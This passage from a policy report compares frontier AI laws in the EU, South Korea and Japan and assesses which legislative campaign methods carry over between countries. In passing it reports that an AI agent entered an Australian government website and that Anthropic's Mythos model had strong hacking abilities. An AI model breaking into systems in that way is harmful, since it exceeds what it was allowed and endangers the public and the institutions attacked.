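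Some European firms want more enforcement. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". Its members mostly use other companies' models, so they benefit when developers have to document their models and keep them secure.

Defenders of the act also hope that other countries will copy it, as many copied the EU's privacy law, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. CSIS doubts that this effect explains why frontier AI laws resemble each other. President Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold before the EU had agreed on its own, and the same experts worked on policy in both the United States and Europe. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then led a group that drafted part of the EU code. CSIS also cites a 2025 Oxford study which found that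 companies' safety frameworks already matched much of the code. This finding weakens the claims that the code is a heavy burden and that it changed much.

The EU goes further than the American states in some respects. Its law covers smaller models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and it lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market. Legislators elsewhere can already copy that power, but they will not know whether it works against a large American company until the Commission uses it.

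## South Korea and Japan: national AI laws in two unitary states

South Korea and Japan can each pass a national AI law without bargaining with states or provinces, and both have done so. South Korea, a presidential system, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Japan, a parliamentary one, passed its AI Promotion Act five months later. The Korean act includes safety duties for very large models, but the government does not generally intend to fine anyone before 2027. The Japanese act has no penalties, though the government now plans to add some.

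### How South Korea merged 19 bills

Korean legislators introduced the first AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the National Assembly's four-year term ends, as the AI bills did in May 2024. Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly* reports that members of the next Assembly revived the idea and the science committee merged 19 bills into one. Any ten of the 300 members can introduce a bill, so overlapping proposals are common. Merging them lets several parties share the credit.

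The law firm Yulchon notes that the committee approved the merged text unanimously on 26 November 2024. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted within hours to lift it, and impeached Yoon on 14 December. The AI bill cleared the legislation and judiciary committee on 17 December. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

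The crisis seems to have made little difference, because the parties had agreed on the text before it began. It did give the veto to the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, who received the bill on 10 January 2025 and had 15 days to sign or reject it, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. A veto would have achieved little, because the Assembly can override one with two-thirds of the members present, and 98% of those present had voted for the bill. The bill became law on 21 January and took effect a year later.

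### What the Korean act requires

The act is largely about developing the industry. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) show that 14 of the original 43 articles promote AI technology and businesses, while six contain the main rules for companies.

| Subject | What the act covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields | Human oversight; notice to users; explanations; a plan to protect users |
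| Very large models | Models trained with about 10^26 operations or more that also meet further risk criteria | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; manage incidents; report the results to the ministry |
| Generative AI | Commercial services | Tell people when realistic images, video or audio come from AI; mark other output at least invisibly |
| Foreign companies | Companies with large revenues or many Korean users | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

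CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the act's opening articles, lists ten high-impact fields, including nuclear safety, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by presidential decree, which a ministry drafts and the cabinet approves without a vote in the Assembly.

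The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the science ministry counts only fully automated systems as high-impact, and that in January 2026 the ministry knew of none in the country. The act's definition does not mention full automation. Under the ministry's narrower reading, a program that ranks job applicants would probably not be subject to the duties for high-impact systems as long as a manager made the final choice.

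The act also left the compute threshold to a decree. The drafts, which Baker Botts describes in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, set it at 10^26 operations and added criteria based on risk. In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model anywhere met the test. Epoch AI counts three models from 2025 above 10^26 operations, so either the extra criteria excluded them or the ministry did not accept outside estimates of their training compute. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the ministry's view may have changed.

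Officials called these safety duties a world first. That is generous, because the EU and California already had similar duties in force.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that ignored the safety duties would therefore face no fine until it disobeyed a ministry order to comply.

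Foreign companies need a representative if, for example, their total revenue is at least 1 trillion won ($662 million, according to the US International Trade Administration). For a company of that size, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue, compared with 0.2% for the smallest company subject to California's full set of duties. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a violation, but the only penalty for ignoring the order is the same small fine. A large developer would be more likely to obey to protect its reputation or government contracts than to avoid the fine.

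### Enforcement and amendments since January 2026

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases. It offered a help desk instead. There is no sign that it has fined anyone. It may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* accuses the ministry of neutralising the act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It cites official documents that describe the intended effect as identical to a moratorium. The ministry replies that it wants companies to comply, not to punish them. A year of advice is reasonable for a small company new to such rules, but harder to justify for the developers of the largest models, who already had to meet similar duties in Europe.

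The Assembly amended the act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025 it passed a text merging nine more bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The changes encouraged public bodies to buy AI and helped people who have trouble using it. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the accompanying decree extended this group to job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, among others. The main provisions took effect on 21 July 2026. The newspaper Edaily (2026) reported that day that companies were still unsure how to tell whether their systems were high-impact.

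Legislators have since begun to propose stricter rules. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Other bills would protect workers whom AI assigns to jobs, or exempt minor uses such as colour correction from the labelling rules.

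By early August, seven of the nine bills were in committee. Kim Sung-won's bill had ten sponsors, the minimum required, so its introduction doesn't show wide support. But the Assembly has merged rival AI bills twice, and a clause on dangerous models could become law as part of a third merged bill.

### Why Japan left out penalties

Japan first considered a stricter law. In May 2024, a paper by a government strategy team discussed when to use binding law and how to treat developers of high-risk AI. By February 2025, the government had changed direction (CSIS, 2025).

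In Japan, an expert group met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. In December, Jiji Press reported that the group wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. But the group did want a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information after serious incidents. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba then told officials to prepare a bill.

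The Japanese government thought the country was using too little AI and blamed this partly on public anxiety. A Cabinet Office summary of the act (2025) begins with these two problems and ends with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. On this view, some government oversight would help adoption by reassuring people, but heavy legal obligations would discourage the companies Japan wanted to attract.

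Japan's cabinet approved the bill in February 2025, and its parliament, the Diet, passed it on 28 May. Ishiba's coalition had no majority in the lower house, so it needed some opposition votes. The act set up a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, with the prime minister as chair, and required it to write a national AI plan. The government can investigate harm to people's rights and then advise companies. One Asia Lawyers (2026) observes that only one of the act's 28 articles is really addressed to companies, and that it directs them to cooperate with the government.

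Breaching that duty carries no penalty, so it is not a binding rule in the sense used for the other laws. Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025) points out that the government might still "name and shame" an offender. This could work on a Japanese company that sells to cautious customers or wants public contracts, but a foreign developer with few ties to the country has less to lose.

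In December 2025, the Japanese government adopted guidelines that supply the detail missing from the country's AI law. They apply to foreign companies operating in Japan as well as domestic ones. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) found that the guidelines encourage each company to take voluntary measures suited to it but set no mandatory standards.

### Japan's move towards binding rules

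Anthropic's Mythos model changed the Japanese government's view of the risks. On 14 July 2026, about three months after Anthropic restricted the model's release, the cabinet revised its seven-month-old national AI plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that the new version warns of growing cyberattacks and calls for a much stronger AI Safety Institute. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today (2026) called Mythos the direct trigger and wrote that Japanese officials increasingly doubted they could leave such models to self-regulation.

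On 27 November a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the country's AI law. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* says that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The fullest account is Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and other reports.

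Voluntary cooperation would remain the general rule. The new duties would apply only to powerful services that could do widespread harm and that have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Their providers would have to:

- block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats;
- notify the government of serious harm or a concrete risk of it;
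- check who is using models with strong hacking abilities.

If a provider did not meet its obligations, the government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored this without good reason, the government could order it to act. Providers would be penalized only for disobeying an order or refusing a request for information. The outline gives no maximum penalty, but the newspaper Nikkei put it at 100 million yen, or about $627,000. That amount would be some 30 times the Korean maximum but less than the $1 million for a first violation in New York.

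Much else remains undecided, including the number of users, the deadline for reports and whether inspectors may enter companies' premises. The outline mentions training compute as one possible measure of a model's power. It also cites the reporting deadlines of California, New York and Illinois as reference points, so American state laws are already influencing another country's national bill.

The case for penalties is based partly on experience, because some providers did not cooperate with the government's investigations, as the outline acknowledges. Providers are currently allowed to refuse. Defenders of the 2025 act can say that it worked as a trial, since the government tried voluntary requests first and now has evidence of who refused. But if a dangerous model had appeared in the meantime, the government could not have required the provider to cooperate.

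### Who campaigned, and about which harms

South Korean lawmakers introduced the first bill more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so fear of frontier models cannot have been the original motive. Frontier risks became more prominent when Seoul hosted an international AI summit in May 2024. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, suggests that the country caught an "AI safety bug" there and that politicians wanted to be at the forefront. The Assembly dealt with sexual deepfakes, the most notorious Korean AI harm of 2024, mainly through criminal law.

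Industry was divided about the timing. Just before the final vote, companies welcomed the act because it ended their uncertainty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. A year later, many start-ups regretted the act. The Startup Alliance, which represents them, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that 98% had no system for complying, and its co-head asked why South Korea had to go first.

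Mok shares that concern and compares the act with an earlier rule that made websites register users' real names, which the Constitutional Court later struck down. A start-up may also have to wait up to 60 days for the ministry to decide whether its product is high-impact. These are fair complaints about the rules for high-impact AI and labelling, but they hardly apply to the rules for very large models, which affect no start-up. The survey is also less alarming than it looks, because many of the companies without a compliance system may have had few duties to comply with.

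Korean digital rights groups complained that the act was too weak because it bans no uses of AI and contains little about the people affected by AI decisions. They were more concerned about surveillance and discrimination than about people losing control of an AI model.

In Japan, the government led the work on the AI law and included organised interests in its meetings. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), list academics and lawyers alongside people from Fujitsu, a software industry association and Keidanren, the main business federation. One member came from a consumer advisers' association. The government also took public comments, and 93% of the 4,557 it received came from individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation (2025). The organisations that replied included newspaper publishers, record companies and an association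 for animation and film, which have an obvious reason to worry about copyright.

Some ruling-party politicians were interested in frontier models before Mythos. In December 2025, a subcommittee of the Liberal Democratic Party (2025) proposed that developers around the world commission Japan's AI Safety Institute to test their models before release. The subcommittee took the British institute as its benchmark. The testing would have been voluntary, but it would have given officials the expertise to enforce a later law.

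There is no sign that a group like ControlAI or PauseAI had much to do with either act, or with Japan's planned bill.

### Do unitary states legislate faster?

Unitary states have not generally passed AI laws sooner than federal ones. Britain, a unitary state, still has no such law, and the dates in other countries do not show that pattern either.

| | First proposal | Passage | Duties begin | Fines possible |
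|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | July 2020, first bill | December 2024 | January 2026 | 2027 at the earliest, in most cases |
| Japan | May 2024, government paper | May 2025 | June to September 2025 | Not yet; bill planned for 2027 |
| European Union | April 2021, first draft | May 2024 | August 2025, for models | August 2026, for models |
| California | February 2024, SB 1047 | September 2025, SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
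| New York | March 2025, first RAISE bill | June 2025; signed December | January 2027 | January 2027 |

South Korea will have taken at least six and a half years to get from its first bill to its first ordinary fine. The EU, with 27 governments to satisfy, took a little over five years to reach the same stage for frontier models. Japan passed its act within a year of the government's paper, but the act contains no penalties.

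The result depends on when the count starts. South Korea took only a month from the merged text to the final vote, and about seven months from the start of the new Assembly, but these periods leave out the years legislators spent on earlier bills. Five cases are also too few to isolate the effect of a unitary constitution, especially when the laws differ so much in strength.

Regional governments have seldom delayed national AI laws, and they did not stop the Canadian and Australian proposals. South Korea and Japan are unitary states, but their leaders still faced obstacles in the legislature. President Yoon's opponents controlled South Korea's National Assembly until he lost office, and Prime Minister Ishiba's coalition lacked a majority in one house of Japan's Diet. The number of parties that had to agree, and how much they disagreed, probably mattered more than whether the country was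 federal.

### Weak duties and delegated details

Both governments won wide agreement for laws that impose few demands on anyone. Japan's government seems to have traded strictness for agreement fairly directly, giving up the stricter approach of early 2024 and getting a law a year later. It now has to return to the Diet to add the penalties it left out, so campaigners who wanted enforceable duties have not gained much time.

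The mild duties in South Korea's law may explain why hardly anyone voted against it, though they did not make it pass quickly. Legislators also avoided arguments by leaving the hardest questions to the ministry, such as how large a model must be for the duties to apply. Similar gaps drew far more criticism in Canada, probably because the act there carried prison terms and heavy fines, so companies had more reason to worry about the missing details.

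Delegation suits a technology that changes this fast. Japan's cabinet could revise its plan three months after Mythos, whereas the bill on penalties will not reach the Diet until 2027. The Korean government can lower its compute threshold without a vote in the Assembly, but it can also raise the threshold without one, and a campaign that had won 260 votes for the act would have no chance to stop the change in the Assembly.

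### Campaigning over decrees and guidelines

Once the Korean act had passed, lobbying moved to the science ministry, which published a draft decree in September 2025. In October the American technology trade group CCIA (2025) submitted comments in Korean, asking for a clearer division of responsibility between companies that develop AI and those that build it into their services. The Business Software Alliance (2025), an international trade group, also wrote in October and December.

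The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December, according to the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. The software alliance dated its second submission 22 December. Two days later, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted. The ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves.

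The ministry's main concession was a grace period, which the September draft already mentioned as a possibility, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. When the ministry opened the formal consultation, it promised that the period would last at least a year. A group that waited for the official deadline therefore missed the stage when officials were most open to persuasion.

Japanese consultations can be shorter still. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the revised national plan. It asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines. The consultation before the 2025 act lasted four weeks and drew thousands of comments from individuals. The experts adopted their final report 12 days after it closed, and the act has the same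 main elements as their draft, so the comments evidently did not persuade the government to change course.

This kind of campaigning favours organisations, such as trade associations, whose permanent staff can read a technical draft and reply within days. Most safety groups lack such staff, but they can partly make up for this by preparing their preferred wording before a consultation opens, or by getting a sympathetic expert onto the panel that writes the first draft. Mass emails are less useful here because the officials who write decrees do not depend on constituents' votes.

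Guidelines can also put some pressure on companies, even when they are not law. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* reports that in August 2026 a Japanese panel broadly approved a non-binding code that asks AI companies to publish information about their training data or explain publicly why they will not. The code protects copyright rather than safety, but campaigners could ask for the same "comply or explain" rule for safety frameworks without needing a new act.

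South Korea's ministry can decide without a vote whether to start fining companies in 2027, so anyone who wants the safety duties enforced has to persuade its officials. Japan's government plans to hold a public consultation before it sends the penalties bill to the Diet. The bill's outline leaves the technical requirements to guidelines, so the people who write those guidelines will largely decide what a developer must do to block a dangerous answer.

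## Which campaign methods carry over between countries

ControlAI has taken the briefings it developed in Westminster to Canada, Germany and the United States, and legislators in Illinois copied much of their frontier AI law from California and New York. Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments diffusion, and their research helps explain why governments adopt some foreign ideas and ignore others. An earlier British campaign, for a climate law, helps show what happens when campaigners try to export their methods.

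### How policies spread

Governments follow each other for at least four reasons, according to *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008). They may learn from a policy's results elsewhere, or imitate a government they look up to, whatever the results. They may compete, for instance by avoiding a rule that would send customers to a neighbour without one. A more powerful government may also coerce them.

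Shipan and Volden tested these explanations on the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They recorded the year each city first passed a law on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to tobacco. They then estimated how the odds of a city passing its first law of each kind in a given year varied with what other governments had already done, controlling for wealth, education, smoking rates and many other factors. The table shows the effect of each mechanism with the others held constant.

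| Mechanism | What they measured | Change in a city's odds of passing a law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already covered by local laws | Up about 38% for every 10 percentage points |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the law | Up about 58% |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | Down about 26% for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
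| Coercion by a state law | Whether the state had a similar law | Down about 29% |
| Coercion by preemption | Whether the state had barred or limited local laws | Down about 94% |

Preemption cut a city's chance of passing a given kind of law in an average year from about 1.5% to roughly 0.1%. The effect of imitation fell by nearly half within two years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer. Bigger cities learned more from others and worried less about competition.

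Shipan and Volden could not observe officials' motives. They measured how much opportunity a city had to learn, and a city that acted after many others might have been following a fashion rather than learning from them. The percentages are also weak evidence about national parliaments, which do not share a legal system or a press as American cities do. But the same four mechanisms are standard in research on countries, as the review *Transnational diffusion* shows.

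These findings suggest that American states have not yet had time to learn much from each other about AI laws. The Illinois Senate voted on its AI safety bill in May 2026, less than five months after California's law took effect and before New York's had. Legislators could see that such a law could pass and that companies had accepted it, but they could hardly tell whether it made anyone safer.

### The climate campaign that Britain exported

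Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to campaign for a law that would force the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% every year. The fullest history is Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. Childs helped run the campaign, so the account may be too favorable, but it also draws on interviews with politicians and officials.

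The group wrote a two-page draft bill, which three senior backbenchers, one from each main party, introduced together in April 2005. The draft did not say how to cut emissions, and the campaign avoided a fight over nuclear power by not opposing it. Campaigners knew that only a government bill could achieve something so large, so they used the draft to give MPs something definite to support.

Local volunteers then collected postcards from constituents. About 200 seemed to be enough to persuade an MP to sign a motion for the law. ControlAI's British supporters have sent between 1,000 and 2,000 emails for each signature the emails are thought to have produced. Volunteers aimed the postcards at particular constituencies, and climate change was a more familiar subject, so the gap does not mean postcards are better than emails.

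In the end 412 MPs signed, but the government gave way only after the opposition joined in. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to modernise his party's image and endorsed the bill on 1 September 2006. David Miliband, the environment secretary, reportedly said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he had promised legislation. The Commons approved the final bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, after MPs and campaigners raised its 2050 target from a 60% cut to an 80% cut. Ministers refused the annual targets that Friends of the Earth wanted.

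Carter and Jacobs's *Explaining Radical Policy Change* attributes the policy change to a "policy window", a period when a problem, a solution and political conditions come together. Stronger science, competition between the parties and a major report on the economics of climate change helped to open it. The Energy Institute stresses the broad coalition and the decision to win over the Conservatives first. On either account, the campaign mattered a good deal but had unusually good timing.

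Friends of the Earth began the European campaign in February 2008, with its sister groups in seven countries. The British Foreign Office helped pay for joint seminars in nine capitals, where British speakers appeared beside officials, business people and campaigners from the host country. Then the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda. Carter and Childs add that the sister groups were smaller, and that individual members of parliament were hard to pressure in countries where voters choose between party lists. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft law, but the government withdrew it just before losing the 2010 election.

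*Taking stock of Climate Change Acts in Europe* (Nash and Steurer, 2019) lists climate acts passed elsewhere between 2011 and 2017, in Austria, Iceland, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden. Of these countries, only Austria, Finland and Ireland had hosted one of the seminars. The other six hosts still had no such act in 2018, though Germany has passed one since. The seminars alone therefore explain little about which countries passed acts. Party lists were not a decisive obstacle either, since Austria and the Nordic countries all use them. They seem to have hindered British campaign methods more than the laws themselves.

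Most of the later climate acts were weaker than Britain's. Of the acts Nash and Steurer examined, only the British, Finnish and Norwegian ones contain a numerical target for 2050. Denmark kept its targets in a government plan, which expired when the government changed in 2015. In Ireland and Finland, campaigners took the British act as their model, but domestic interests got its most ambitious parts left out. Irish business and farming groups lobbied especially hard. The idea of a climate law has still spread widely. The London School of Economics lists nearly 60 countries with one in *Climate Change Laws of the World*.

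### Signed statements

Asking legislators to sign a statement works best where they can sign without their party's permission and each answers to a constituency. In Britain, 125 parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement in 16 months, and some later opened debates and proposed amendments. In Germany, where parties control more of the seats, ControlAI listed one supporter in April 2026.

Campaigns have reproduced their access to politicians in other countries more easily than their success in collecting signatures. lgonza reports that one ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. In the same time, with little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices. Politicians in several systems evidently welcome a short briefing on an unfamiliar subject.

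ControlAI's campaign does not yet have as much political support as The Big Ask had. A majority of MPs in every party supported The Big Ask's motion, and the leader of the opposition adopted its cause. Far fewer MPs have signed ControlAI's statement, and there is little sign that British party leaders are competing to be the toughest on AI.

Signatures have had a clearer effect in the United States, where state legislators used them to oppose federal preemption. The legislators were asking Congress to leave the law unchanged, which is easier to achieve in a system where many actors can block a bill.

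### Ready-drafted bills

A draft bill saves a politician work and shows that a demand is practical. How campaigners can use it depends on who may introduce a bill. One legislator is enough in Britain or the US Congress, but it takes ten in South Korea and 32 in the Bundestag. In the EU, campaigners would normally have to persuade the Commission to introduce it.

ControlAI wrote Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill in Britain and advised on the one that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Its advice on the American bill is better evidence of its influence in Washington than the number of briefings it has given.

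The American text differs from the British one. ControlAI's founder writes that the group gave congressional offices of both parties a draft that would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Sanders and Casar added a pause on all advanced AI and a new federal department.

Foreign help can become a liability. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a conservative commentary, repeated a claim that the American bill "was drafted in London", but the evidence it quoted from TIME magazine showed only that ControlAI had been consulted. Campaigners who export a draft should expect this attack, which is easy to understand and hard to rebut briefly. Local sponsors who can explain every clause themselves are probably the best defence. Friends of the Earth reduced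 the same risk at its seminars by drawing half the panel from the host country.

A draft bill can also be useful even if it doesn't pass. The climate campaign's two-page bill failed as a backbench proposal, but the government later introduced its own version.

### Amendments to bills already moving

Attaching AI safety provisions to another bill requires a bill that its sponsors are determined to pass and rules that allow additions on a new subject. Most legislatures have such bills, so the method carries over fairly well between countries, but whoever controls the final text usually decides which provisions stay in.

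In March 2026, Sobel proposed a "kill switch" amendment to Britain's cyber security bill, with the support of 11 MPs, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. Data centres would have had to install emergency shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). They could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government rejected the idea (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*) and on 19 October proposed its own, narrower clause on AI security incidents. Much of the detail will come later in regulations, after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*), so companies will have another chance to soften it.

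Peers can also defeat ministers. In March 2026 the Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. The minister objected because the offence required no intent and would not reach overseas companies, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. The peers also accepted the government's alternative, a broad power to change online safety law by regulation. A defeat in the Lords can put pressure on ministers, but the Commons can reverse it.

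Attempts to add AI provisions to bills already under negotiation have had mixed results. EU legislators added a ban on AI-made sexual images to the Digital Omnibus after a scandal made the subject urgent. In the United States, negotiators on the 2025 defence bill dropped AI provisions that each side wanted. An amendment is much more likely to succeed with the support of a minister or a party's leaders than with a good argument alone.

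### Committee hearings

Legislative committees take evidence in almost every democracy, so campaigners there can ask to appear. The effect of their evidence depends on the committee's powers and, in parliamentary systems, on whether ministers want advice.

In Canada, hearings let several prominent supporters of a ban make their case publicly but do not seem to have led to a bill. Australia's government was slow even to respond to one committee's call for an AI act, but it quickly adopted most of another committee's advice after the Medicare breach. By then, ministers had changed their minds about the risk and needed proposals quickly. The second committee was not obviously more persuasive than the first.

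Committees matter more in the United States than in Canada because American committee chairs can stop a bill. A hearing in Washington may be the start of a law, or it may be the only attention a proposal ever gets. Campaigners therefore can't use a friendly hearing in Ottawa to predict what one would achieve in Washington.

### Copying between regions

Campaigning region by region produced the strongest sequence of laws so far, in California, New York and Illinois. This method requires a constitution that lets regions regulate AI developers and a national legislature that does not stop them. Campaigners in Britain, Japan and South Korea cannot use it for frontier models, and EU law leaves Germany's states little room to legislate. Canadian provinces have some of the necessary powers but have used them on other subjects.

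Even within the United States, politics has partly shaped the spread of these laws. Utah's bill resembled California's law but failed after the White House intervened. Under the smoking study's categories, this was informal coercion, while the FRONTIER Act's ban on new duties under state law would be formal coercion.

When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, it left a three-month gap in which towns could pass their own and keep them. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before, as Shipan and Volden note. If Congress announced a similar gap before preempting state AI laws, states might rush through frontier laws with little time to write them well.

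Local laws can also influence higher levels of government. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether city smoking laws encouraged states to act or relieved the pressure on them. City laws encouraged state action where state legislatures were more professional and health groups were strong, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*. Congress has large staffs and hears from active AI safety groups, so state AI laws seem more likely to encourage it to act than to relieve the pressure. The FRONTIER Act supports this view, since its sponsors borrowed the Illinois audit almost intact.

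### Election spending

Election spending is mainly an American campaign method. Candidates in the United States raise large sums themselves, outside groups may spend without limit, and members of Congress can vote against their party leadership. British law caps spending by candidates and outside groups and bans political advertising on television. A donor in Britain could still pay for research or briefings, but could not spend enough on elections to try to decide dozens of seats.

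The method is also poorly proven in the United States, where nobody has shown that the pro-safety groups' spending changed any results in the 2026 midterms. Victories by the candidates they backed may still make legislators less afraid of the industry's money, but that effect would be hard to reproduce in a country where the industry does not fund candidates as heavily.

### Using incidents to gain attention

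Campaigners have used the incidents of 2026 in nearly every country. In an article for LBC, Miotti called the outcry over an Anthropic engineer's resignation a "prime opportunity" to work towards an international ban. According to Mynet, the Hugging Face attack did more than any other event to alert legislators in Britain and the United States. Mondaq describes an open letter in which 100 companies, including OpenAI and Google, added to the alarm by warning that AI-coordinated attacks would become more widespread within months.

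Using an incident to press for a law requires no particular procedure, so this method carries over best. It works fastest where a government can act without much bargaining. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, ministers in Britain, Australia and Japan all proposed binding duties. In the United States, where passing a law takes many more agreements, the president signed a largely voluntary accord with the companies.

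Governments usually respond to the incident itself more than to what campaigners want. Australia, where an AI agent had entered a government website, promised rules on security and incident reporting. Japan's plan concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons. Neither government agreed to ban superintelligence. This is reasonable from a minister's point of view, since a break-in shows that security failed but does not by itself show that a whole line of research must stop. Supporters of a ban reply that waiting for an incident large enough to prove their case would be reckless.

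### The methods compared

| Method | What it depends on | Where tried, and result so far | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements | Legislators who can sign freely and answer to constituents | Britain: debates and amendments, no law. US states: letters that helped to block preemption. Germany: one listed supporter in April 2026 | To similar parliaments; less well where parties control seats |
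| Ready-drafted bills | How many legislators it takes to introduce a bill | Britain and US Congress: introduced, not passed | As a source of text; needs local sponsors |
| Amendments | A bill that must pass, and support from those who control it | Britain: a government clause after backbench attempts. EU: a ban on sexual images. US: several dropped | Widely |
| Committee hearings | The committee's powers and the government's interest | Australia: advice adopted. Canada: no bill. Britain: two reports calling for new rules | Widely, with very different effects |
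| Copying between regions | Regional power to regulate developers | US states: three laws, and a failure in Utah | Only to some federal states |
| Election spending | Expensive elections and loose limits on spending | US: allies elected, effect on votes unproven | Hardly |
| Using incidents | A government ready to act and a proposal to hand | Britain, Australia, Japan: binding duties proposed. US: a voluntary accord | Very widely |

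### What travels and what stays behind

AI laws spread between countries most easily through provisions that drafters can copy from one text into another. President Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in three American state laws and in South Korea's draft decree. The EU's lower figure of 10^25 is in the Sanders bill. New York's abandoned audit clause became law in Illinois and then a model for Congress. Japanese officials have cited American reporting deadlines while planning their own.

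Definitions carry over less exactly. Both superintelligence bills define the term by the danger a system poses, but only the American bill also compares the system with human performance.

Countries can copy a threshold from another country's law even after the reasons for it have weakened, and the copied rule may have much less force. South Korea's threshold matches California's, but its maximum fine is about $20,000, compared with $1 million in California. Similarly, several countries adopted the framework of Britain's climate law without its binding targets. Campaigners who count the countries with "an AI safety law" could therefore badly overestimate their progress.

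Knowledge of legislative procedure rarely carries over between countries. Other countries don't have to adopt Britain's Ten Minute Rule or New York's practice of rewriting a law after passage, and knowing about either is of little use in Germany. Electoral pressure also varies by country, since letters from constituents matter little where officials make the decisions or party lists determine who is elected. Campaigners cannot use regional laws in a country whose regions lack the power to pass them.

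A campaign expanding to other countries might share its drafting and research internationally but leave tactics to people who know the local system. This takes more resources than sending the same briefing everywhere. A small group may reasonably start with briefings, which need little local knowledge, and adapt once it learns who actually controls the law.

### Do opponents' methods travel better?

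Opponents in every system examined here have argued that binding rules will drive away investment, delay new models and help foreign rivals. This competitiveness argument does not depend on any particular procedure. It is especially effective with ministers, who hope to attract data centres and can stop a bill by doing nothing. Britain, Canada and Australia all put off general AI laws while promoting AI investment, though each also had other reasons for the delay.

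The smoking study gives some support to the argument against going first. Cities hesitated to pass a law when their neighbours had none, and small cities hesitated most. South Korean start-ups raised the same concern when they asked why their country had to go first. A government with a small market has good reason to fear that companies will serve it last. The argument is weaker in California or the EU, because developers can hardly abandon those markets. It is weaker still when the rules cover foreign and domestic developers alike, because a company that moves its office abroad gains little if it must still follow the rules to sell in the country it left.

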